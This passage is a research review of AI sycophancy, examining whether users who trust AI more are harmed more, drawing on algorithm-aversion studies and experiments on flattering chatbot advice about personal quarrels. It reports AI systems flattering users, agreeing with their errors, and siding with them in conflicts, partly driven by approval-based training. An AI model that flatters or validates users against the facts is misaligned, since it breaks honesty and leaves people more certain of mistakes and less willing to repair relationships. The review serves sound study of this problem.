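# How Differences in User Trust Change Who Is Harmed by Agreeable AI

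## What agreeable AI is, and how trust could change its harm

AI sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Chatbots do this on subjects ranging from arithmetic to marriage trouble. The harm may fall mainly on people who trust AI a great deal, since they would take its agreement seriously. If so, they should be protected first, but if not, measures aimed at them would miss much of the harm.

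In the simplest cases, the assistant agrees with a factual error, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. This counts as sycophancy only if the assistant could have answered correctly, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions that a model gets right when nobody has offered an opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) likewise defines sycophancy as changing a factual answer in response to the user's view.

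Other cases have no correct answer to check against. Suppose a user says after a quarrel, "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant replies that the user's actions make sense and were right for them. The assistant has contradicted what the user said but told them what they hoped to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call it social sycophancy when a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a claim about the world. They measured it against other people's judgments, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

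A crowd's verdict is a debatable standard, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) stresses that whether validation is a fault depends on context. Comforting someone in grief, for example, is not a failure of honesty. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself. They ask it many times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, is good or bad. If the model gives the same verdict at least 80% of the time, they ask again in a new conversation, adding only that the user prefers the opposite. Across 17 models, verdicts reversed between about 5% and 56% of the time, with more capable models reversing less often.

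Training on approval explains much of this. Developers show people pairs of answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a small amount of such training increases agreement with users' mistakes if, on average, the reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones. They found this bias in publicly available reward models on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's error. Selecting high-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. These findings are consistent with a well-known failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. Users who tried the update before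 launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a user's belief that a system is capable, or that it is honest and well-meaning. Reliance means acting on its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and points out that either can occur without the other. People may trust a system merely because it agrees with them, or rely on one they think little of.

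Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found the latter pattern in interviews with eight graduate students. The students trusted teaching staff more than AI but used AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One called it terrible at maths but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight students are too few to generalise from, but a much larger survey found a similar pattern. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that over half of the more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI. In the same survey, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 66% used it regularly and intentionally, so at least one respondent in six was a regular user unwilling to trust it.

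Trust is still related to what people do. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment in which people reconsidered a decision after talking to a chatbot, those who rated the chatbot as more competent relied on it somewhat more (a modest standardised coefficient of 0.21). The kind of trust measured may also matter. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates a general disposition to trust from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned from experience. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found the general disposition did not predict reliance on AI, and hypothesises that a user's current trust in the particular assistant does. A questionnaire about AI in general could therefore miss the kind of trust that predicts reliance. Ideally, that trust would be calibrated, rising and falling with the system's accuracy. People also give machine advice too little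 or too much weight for reasons unrelated to flattery, which have their own research literature.

Belief in competence also differs from belief in good character. The psychologists Malle and Ullman built a widely used questionnaire around this distinction, and the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists its items. They include "reliable", "skilled" and "consistent" for performance trust, and "sincere", "candid" and "principled" for moral trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) summarises the pair's findings as showing that people tend to care mostly about performance with machines, but about both kinds of trust with other people.

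For sycophancy, the moral half of trust may deserve more attention. A flattering assistant can be extremely capable but lack candour, so a user who rightly concludes that it knows a lot still can't tell whether it will say unwelcome things. Cheng and colleagues found that participants in their experiments described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" and "fair", misjudging its character rather than its skill.

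### Three hypotheses

There are at least three plausible stories about how trust bears on the harm, and they conflict.

**Trust amplifies.** On this account people accept advice from sources they trust, so unwarranted agreement moves a trusting user further. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make the idea precise without assuming that the user is gullible. Their user starts with some evidence d₀, forms a hypothesis h* and tells it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with an example drawn from how the world really is. A sycophantic one replies with an example d₁ drawn from how the world would be if h* were true. The user, taking the reply for impartial evidence, updates in the textbook way:

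p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Users' updated beliefs exactly equal their old ones when averaged over all the hypotheses they might bring and all the replies they might get, so on average they get no closer to the truth. Yet each user keeps receiving examples that fit their hypothesis, h*, and grows steadily more confident in it. This happens only because users assume the chatbot picks its examples impartially, which is a form of moral trust. A user who did not assume this would have less reason to grow confident.

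A competing view is that trust hardly matters, because a sycophantic assistant repeats what the user already believes and so doesn't need to persuade them. Trust should matter most when advice is surprising. A sceptic who is told "you were right all along" can distrust the assistant and still keep the same opinion, uncorrected.

Batista and Griffiths's own experiment gives this some support. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule governing sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot supplied further examples. Among participants whose examples were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to flatter. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random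 group and rose by 5 with the ordinary chatbot.

The experiment neither varied nor measured trust, but trust could affect how sure people become much more than how often they stay wrong. The added confidence depends on people taking the chatbot's examples as a fair sample, but they can fail to discover the rule even if they don't make that assumption. Every example the chatbot gave was a true instance of the rule. Participants needed one that broke their guess, and doubting the chatbot's motives would not by itself have supplied it. A distrustful user would still have to look for contrary evidence elsewhere.

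Regular users may notice that the assistant agrees with nearly everything and learn to discount its agreement. If so, the heaviest users, who may also be the most trusting, would be the hardest to mislead with any one piece of flattery.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested a version of this by simulation. They ran 100-round conversations about a claim that was either true or false, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. Naive users assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Informed users knew that it might flatter them, and inferred from its replies how often it did. Informed users became falsely certain far less often than naive users at every level of sycophancy. But when the chatbot flattered in 10–50% of its replies, they still became falsely certain more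 often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, their risk dropped again because they could more easily detect the flattery.

In the simulation, informed users also found bias harder to detect when the chatbot could state only true facts and flattered them by choosing which ones to mention. This kind of chatbot misled them more than one that made things up, so learning protects best against the crudest flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar. In that study, people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. They seem to mind obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) more than uncritical agreement. Obsequiousness went with unfavourable impressions, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations and excitement went with favourable impressions.

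Chandra and colleagues' informed users are also perfect reasoners who were told what to look for. Real users can't learn from mistaken agreement until they find out it was mistaken, and they may never find out if the conversation was about, say, a quarrel with a sister. Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee caution either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with higher AI literacy relied on the chatbot more.

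### How harm adds up across groups

Even if trusting users turn out to be easier to mislead, it does not follow that they suffer most of the harm. That depends on four quantities:

harm to a group = number of users × exposure × susceptibility × severity

Exposure is how much sycophantic advice a user receives, which depends on how often they use AI and what they use it for. Jiang and colleagues found that models reversed themselves on 32% of questions about relationships but only 13% of those about health, so two people who use AI equally often can receive quite different amounts of sycophantic advice. Susceptibility is how much a given amount of that advice changes a user's beliefs or actions. Severity is how bad the consequences of those changes are. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also makes severity a separate dimension in its classification of sycophantic replies.

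As an example with invented numbers, suppose 30% of users have high trust, get twice the exposure of everyone else and are 1.3 times as susceptible, while severity is equal. Their total harm is 0.3 × 2 × 1.3 = 0.78 units, and the other 70% suffer 0.7 × 1 × 1 = 0.70 units. The high-trust group therefore bears 0.78/1.48, or about 53%, of the harm. On average, a high-trust user suffers 2.6 times as much harm as another user, but nearly half the total harm still falls on people who do not trust AI much.

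The result does not depend much on which hypothesis is right. If the high-trust group still has twice the exposure but both groups are equally susceptible, as they would be if trust hardly mattered, the high-trust share of the harm is 46%. If experience protects high-trust users, so that they are only 0.7 times as susceptible as the rest, their share is 38%. For the high-trust 30% to bear nine-tenths of the harm, each member would have to suffer 21 times as much as an average member of the rest. Susceptibility alone seems unlikely to produce a gap that wide, but differences in severity might. If harm to the high-trust group were five times as serious, its share in the original example would rise to 85%.

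The formula is crude because it multiplies group averages, so it understates the harm if the most exposed members of a group are also the most susceptible. It also assumes that harm increases in proportion to flattery, which is doubtful where harm begins only past some threshold, such as when a person becomes nearly certain of a false belief and acts on it.

### Trust as a moderator and as a result

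The hypotheses disagree about susceptibility. If susceptibility varies with trust, then trust is a moderator, meaning a trait or condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. *When Does Competence Matter?* (Zheng, Wang and Pinto, 2023) gives an example from research on trust itself: a person's competence makes others trust them more only if they also seem to have good character. Character moderates the effect of competence, so the two multiply rather than add.

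One can write the effect of sycophancy on a user as a + b × trust, where a is the effect on someone with no trust and b, the moderation, is how much the effect changes with each unit of trust. Suppose an hour with a flattering assistant, compared with a neutral one, raises people's conviction that they were in the right by one point on a seven-point scale, for trusting and sceptical users alike. Then b is zero, even if the trusting users were more convinced to begin with. Estimating b generally takes many more participants than estimating the average effect, because b is a difference between two differences, so a study that finds no moderation may just have been too small to detect it.

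Experiments on personal advice have found that sycophancy also raises trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users who talked to an assistant designed to be objective trusted it about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than users of the ordinary version. Flattery can therefore produce trust, which may make later flattery more effective and raise trust further.

The timing of the measurement therefore matters. A study might give everyone a flattering assistant, ask afterwards how much they trust it, and find that the most trusting participants have also become the most self-righteous. Trust may have amplified the flattery's effect, or some participants may have enjoyed the flattery more, which made them both more trusting and more self-righteous. Measuring trust before the conversation rules out the second explanation, though trusting people may still differ from sceptics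 in age, personality or how they use AI. Varying trust at random, for instance by giving participants different accounts of the assistant's record, solves that problem too. Inferring trust from age or frequency of use is weaker than any of these methods, because a frequent user may trust the assistant, be experienced with AI, or be a student with no one else to ask.

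## When people reject or prefer a machine's advice

Psychologists compared advice from machines with advice from people long before chatbots existed. Their experiments mostly used statistical models and numerical estimates, and two of the best known seem to contradict each other. One found that people reject good machine advice, and the other found that they prefer it. Much of the difference depends on what people are deciding and what they have seen the machine do, which casts doubt on whether "high-trust user" describes a fixed kind of person.

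### Two opposite findings

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to use details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done compared with their classmates.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

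Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better in practice, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. Among only the people who saw the model do better, the reluctance was still statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

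Confidence ratings suggest why. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts barely changed, even after they saw that their mistakes were larger than the model's. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes this double standard to people expecting machines to be nearly perfect. They then see a single error as a basic fault in the machine, but blame a human's error on circumstances.

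This pattern became known as algorithm aversion, which means giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, or less than the same advice from a person. The experiment randomly selected which participants saw the model's errors, so it comes close to varying performance trust at random.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a finer measure than a choice between two forecasters. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then estimated again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they covered:

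weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 60, is advised 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a weight of (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it fully.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged guesses. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and the people's advice a weight of 0.30. The gap also appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would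 find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task, and on average they wrongly expected people to favour the human advice.

People can prefer a machine's advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, so they would have done best to adopt its figure outright. They gave it a weight of only 0.34.

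### Errors, expertise, difficulty and the kind of task

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model's performance either preferred the model or were indifferent. Their own participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Both sets of results are consistent with people starting out fairly well disposed towards a machine and becoming less so after seeing it make a mistake.

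Whether people take a machine's advice also depends on whose judgement they would otherwise rely on. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone a track record. In their version, 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant, but 66% bet on it over their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore attachment to one's own opinion.

Experts showed this attachment most strongly. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

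Difficulty, by contrast, can make people rely more on a machine's advice. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had people count the crowd in a photograph, then gave them the correct number and attributed it either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to 5,000 other people. On easy photographs, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than other people's. On hard ones, the weight they gave other people's advice rose by 0.13, and the algorithm's lead grew by 0.04. So difficulty mostly made people readier to take advice from either source, with a small extra gain for the algorithm. That extra gain is uncertain, since Bogert and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite effect.

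In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. Bad advice reduced the weight people gave to the crowd by 11 percentage points and the weight they gave to the algorithm by more than 14. This agrees with the earlier finding that mistakes reduce people's trust in machines more than their trust in other people, although the difference here is modest.

The kind of task seems to matter more than its difficulty. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no attention to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the examples of sales forecasts,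 where people prefer the machine, and skin cancer diagnosis, where they resist it even though it does at least as well as a doctor. People can also see the same task differently, as when a recruiter thinks of sorting applications as routine and the applicant thinks of it as personal. One weakness of the meta-analysis is that coders, rather than the original participants, judged how capable the AI seemed and how personal each task was.

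A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among 76,142 consumers, which had almost disappeared in the most recent years. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies. Robots drew the most negative responses in this review but stronger appreciation than algorithms in the other, so the averages evidently depend on which studies are included.

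According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises another meta-analysis, people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no clear preference when they only judged its content. The preference for human advice weakened when the matter had little personal relevance.

Experiments with chatbots suggest that people are less reluctant to take a machine's advice on personal matters than these results imply. Going by the results, people should be most reluctant when the subject is something like a quarrel with a partner, which is personal, calls for attention to the individual and requires a decision. That would be reassuring about sycophancy, because people would be less likely to listen to a machine that sided with them.

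### Advice from chatbots

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in a similar style. They randomly assigned 642 participants to three groups, and each participant considered five dilemmas. The first group read no advice and said they would rather hear from an AI than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second read Appiah's and GPT-4's replies with the sources labelled, and thought the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third read both replies without labels and thought the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases.

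The jump from 27% to 47% may overstate how much reading the advice changed people's preferences, because the question changed too. The first group said whom they would like advice from, while the others said which reply was more useful. People who saw labelled and unlabelled replies answered the same question, and knowing the source reduced preference for the AI's replies by about seven percentage points. Most of the resistance was therefore to the idea of AI advice, and relatively little remained once people had read it.

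People's stated trust in an adviser can also differ from how much the adviser influences them. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models changed their minds about everyday moral dilemmas as much as the humans did. A survey of whom these participants trusted would have underestimated the models' effect on them.

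*Personalized to Persuade* sets a chatbot against human experts. Its 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks and recommended setting money aside for them, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% now rejected it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice, but that would not easily explain why the shift was so lopsided.

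Participants were randomly assigned an assistant style, but their trust was only measured, after their second decision. They rated their trust in the assistant's competence and their emotional trust, roughly how comfortable they felt relying on it. People who thought the assistant more competent lost more confidence in the experts (a standardised coefficient of 0.20), while people with more emotional trust lost less (−0.20). This difference may be real, in which case a questionnaire that added the two ratings together could miss both effects. But the scales have a correlation of nearly 0.8, and opposite signs can be unreliable when such similar measures go into one model. Another possible explanation is that people who had just sided with the assistant had a reason to call it competent.

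The study also gives reason not to guess people's trust from other traits. Frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more in both senses, yet frequency of use had no detectable direct effect on their decisions. People with higher self-rated AI literacy thought the assistant was less competent but relied on it more. A simple scale from sceptical to trusting would not predict either pattern.

### A kind of person or a passing state

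Some people seem more inclined than others to take advice from machines. In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, Sharan and Romano (2020) had volunteers guess whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. Some received suggestions that supposedly came from earlier players, others from an AI. People with a strong sense of control over their own lives followed fewer suggestions, whichever source they had. They differed in their openness to advice in general, which a questionnaire might mistake for trust in AI.

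Other traits do concern machines in particular, but they describe quite different people. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, warn that people who are anxious about close relationships may prefer AI's advice irrationally and so adopt its mistakes. *Who resists algorithmic advice?*, which reports four studies with 2,450 people, found that those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to seek an AI's input, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Logg and colleagues found that more numerate people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice but not to other people's. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in the weight people gave the algorithm. A group chosen for its high trust in AI could therefore contain both anxious people and careful reasoners, and only some of them would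 be trusting it without good reason.

Each participant in the ethical-advice experiment judged several dilemmas, so we can roughly compare the effects of the person and the situation. According to Meincke and colleagues' statistical model, a typical person who had read no advice would choose the AI for a typical dilemma about 25% of the time, and someone more favourable to AI than five-sixths of the participants would do so 42% of the time. A typical person who had read the labelled replies would choose it 46% of the time. Reading two replies (and answering a slightly different question) therefore made as much difference as being unusually favourable to AI advice. Among people who had read the replies, which dilemma they were judging mattered nearly as much as who was judging it.

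People's beliefs about an adviser similarly affect how much they rely on the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that 17,296 people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. This information about quality was the only feature, among those of people and tasks that the paper examined, that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

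"High-trust user" therefore seems to describe a real but fairly mild tendency, and a person's trust can also change with the task, how good the adviser seems and the last mistake the person noticed. The evidence for the tendency is also limited, because answering five dilemmas consistently in one sitting does not show that a person will be just as trusting next year. A person might well trust a chatbot with a tax form and ignore its advice about a divorce, and a label based on a single questionnaire would then be wrong about one of the two.

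### When the advice agrees

Almost everything above concerns advice that differs from what a person already thinks. Sycophantic advice often matches it, and then the usual measure, weight on advice, can't be calculated. The formula divides by the distance between the person's first estimate and the advice. If someone's first estimate is 60 and the assistant also says 60, that distance is zero, so the result is undefined whatever the person does next.

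The weight can also mislead when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 60, the advice 61 and the final estimate 62, the weight is (62 − 60)/(61 − 60) = 2. Logg and colleagues, following common practice, cut any value above 1 down to 1. A user whom flattery pushed beyond the advice would then look the same as one who fully accepted it. If a user stayed at 60 but went from fairly sure to certain, the estimates would not show the change.

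Advice that agrees with a person's mistake does harm by adding that extra certainty and by failing to correct the mistake. Logg and colleagues measured certainty in the photograph experiment. Confidence rose from 71 to 80 on a 100-point scale when people thought the advice came from an algorithm, but only to 75 when they thought the same advice came from other people. Participants were generally moving towards a nearly perfect answer, so some of their added confidence was justified. It is an open question whether the difference would be as large if the advice merely repeated a person's mistake.

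The flood-barrier experiment includes a case close to this one. Some participants rejected the budget from the start, and the assistant's arguments supported that choice. About nine in ten of them kept to it, but their decisions cannot show whether the assistant strengthened their view or they would have kept to it anyway.

The missing correction can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose the true answer is 80 and two users both start at 60. An honest assistant tells them 80. A sceptic who gives its advice a weight of 0.2 ends at 64, and a trusting user who gives it 0.6 ends at 72. A sycophantic assistant tells both of them 60, and both stay there. They finish equally wrong, but compared with what an honest assistant would have done for them, the sceptic has lost 4 points of accuracy and the trusting user 12. In general,

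loss from missing correction = weight on advice × distance between the first estimate and the truth

When an assistant only repeats what users believe, trust need not affect how wrong they end up, but it does affect how much they lose by not getting honest advice. The national security professionals would therefore have lost little by getting flattery instead, because they would have ignored an honest adviser anyway. Compared with having no assistant at all, neither user has lost any accuracy, and the only harm is false confidence. The formula also assumes that people give unwelcome advice as much weight as neutral advice. Someone convinced that they were right in a quarrel may dismiss honest criticism however much they usually trust the assistant, and then flattery would harm them less than the formula implies.

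Algorithm aversion probably won't protect people much in these situations. Logg and colleagues found the preference for machines weakest when people had to give up their own judgement, which users don't have to do when an assistant agrees with them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the model after seeing the true result of each of its 15 forecasts, but someone asking about a family quarrel may never get that kind of feedback.

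## Advice on personal conflicts: sceptical and trusting users compared

Quarrels are a useful test case because people usually tell an assistant only their own side. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) ran three experiments on such conflicts with 2,405 people in the United States. Flattering advice made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up. Survey answers suggest that it affected trusting people more, but the one experiment in which random assignment substantially changed trust found no sign of this.

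### Three experiments on flattery and criticism

Two of the experiments used imaginary conflicts adapted from posts on the Reddit forum described earlier. In one story, the narrator tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, finds out and spends the rest of Christmas in tears. Forum users had judged the narrator in the wrong in all four stories, but GPT-4o had sided with the narrator.

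Participants imagined being the narrator and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story. Finally, they rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

In the style experiment (804 people), participants also got, at random, either a plain reply or one that sounded like a warm, chatty friend. In the label experiment (801 people), all the replies were plain and written by AI, but some participants were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had.

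In the live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. The flattering version was realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at similar rates when Cheng and colleagues gave them the same conversations.

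The table shows how much flattery changed each rating compared with criticism. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Style experiment | Label experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

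The effects on people's judgement were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Even there, those who had talked to the flattering assistant rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

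Flattery also raised trust by roughly 6–9% in the style and live-chat experiments, and made people about 13% more likely to say they would return to the assistant.

One possible explanation of the effect on repair does not depend on trust. In the live chats, the flattering assistant invited users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical assistant did. As in the number-rule experiment, distrusting the assistant would not by itself give users what it had left out.

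### Signs that trust amplifies the effect

Two survey measures suggest that trusting people were more susceptible. In the label experiment, flattery had a larger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective. The interaction coefficient, which measures how much the effect changes as perceived objectivity rises, was 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for willingness to repair. In the style experiment, the effect on feeling in the right grew by 0.30 for each extra point on a short questionnaire about attitudes to AI.

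The published standard errors imply that attitudes to AI had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Someone one standard deviation more favourable to AI than average would therefore move by about 2.5 points, and someone equally far below average by about 1.6. The enthusiast is a little over one and a half times as susceptible, but the sceptic is still clearly affected.

The live-chat results leave it unclear whether attitudes to AI change the effects of agreeable AI. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that attitudes did not reliably change the effect on feeling in the right. Attitudes did seem to change the effect on willingness to repair, by −0.20 for each point on the attitude scale. If attitudes made no difference, a result that strong would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But the researchers tested about 20 traits and categories for each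 outcome, so some would appear to matter by chance. After correction for this, the result was no longer significant (q = 0.31, where the usual limit is 0.05).

The correction is reasonable for a single experiment, but the style experiment produced almost the same estimate, −0.21, which just missed significance after its own correction. The precision-weighted average of the two is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.055. That is hard to attribute to chance, although choosing these two results after seeing them makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the live-chat figure is right, flattery reduced willingness to repair by about 0.8 points in someone one standard deviation more favourable to AI than average, and by less than 0.2 points in someone one standard deviation less favourable than average.

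Trusting users' response to criticism might account for much of that gap. Across both versions of the live chat, people more favourable to AI were somewhat more willing to repair the relationship, by 0.16 for each point of attitude. Combined with the interaction of −0.20, this implies a slope of about 0.26 among people who were criticised and only 0.06 among those who were flattered. Enthusiasts were therefore more willing than sceptics to repair the relationship after criticism, but about equally willing after flattery. This resembles the loss from missing correction described in the previous section.

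### The trouble with asking afterwards

All of these results may have the weakness described earlier, that a conversation can affect the trust measured after it. Participants answered the attitude questionnaire after receiving the advice, and they could hardly have rated the adviser's objectivity before hearing from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts at 4 on the seven-point scale of feeling in the right. Half of the people who receive flattery are persuaded by it, move to 6 and call the adviser objective. Half of those who receive criticism are persuaded by it, move to 2 and also call the adviser objective. Everyone else stays at 4 and calls the adviser biased. Compared with criticism, flattery appears to raise scores by 6 − 2 = 4 points among people who called the adviser objective, and by 4 − 4 = 0 among those who called it biased. Perceived objectivity has no influence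 in this example, because people were persuaded or not for some other reason and then rated the adviser accordingly, but an analyst would find that it greatly amplifies sycophancy.

General attitudes to AI should be more stable than an opinion of one adviser, but a conversation could still affect them. Someone who accepted the critical assistant's point and decided to apologise may have come away thinking better of AI, while someone who resented the criticism may have come away thinking worse of it. That would produce the pattern seen in the live chat, where favourable attitudes to AI were associated with willingness to repair the relationship mainly among people who had been criticised.

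Cheng and colleagues interpret the objectivity result more strongly. Replying to a letter in *Science* in July 2026, they called it evidence that perceptions of objectivity make sycophancy "more pernicious", according to passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). That may be true, but their experiment does not distinguish it from the reverse explanation. Participants' unprompted comments don't settle the matter either, because similar shares described each assistant as objective or unbiased, about 7% of those who had chatted with the flattering one and about 8% of those who had chatted with the critical one.

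### Changing trust at random

The label experiment avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to see the reply labelled as written by a human or not. Their reaction to the advice cannot have affected which label they saw, so any difference between the two groups must come from the label or from chance.

Participants who thought the reply came from a human rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust than those who thought it came from an AI. They also rated its quality higher and were more willing to return to its source. Flattery raised moral trust by 0.68 points, less than the human label did. But the label did not significantly change how right participants felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how much flattery affected either. Lower trust in replies labelled as AI therefore did not detectably protect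 participants from the effects of flattery.

This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that trust amplifies flattery. In the style experiment, each additional point of favourable attitude was associated with about 0.37 points more moral trust and a 0.30-point larger effect on feeling in the right. If attitudes worked entirely through moral trust, each additional point of moral trust would increase the effect by about 0.8 points. The human label should then have increased it by about 0.9 points, which the experiment would probably have detected.

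However, labelling a reply as human or machine changes more than trust. People may think a human stranger is more sincere and a machine more impartial, and the effects of these beliefs could cancel out. The experiment also varied trust in a reply to an imaginary problem, and that trust may matter less than the trust someone builds over months with a particular assistant.

Two other comparisons fit the same pattern. In the style experiment, a warm tone changed how much moral trust people placed in a flattering AI, but not how the flattery affected their judgement. In a larger live-chat experiment, warnings about sycophancy lowered trust but did not reliably make people less sure of themselves or more willing to make amends (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*).

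### How many people a test of moderation needs

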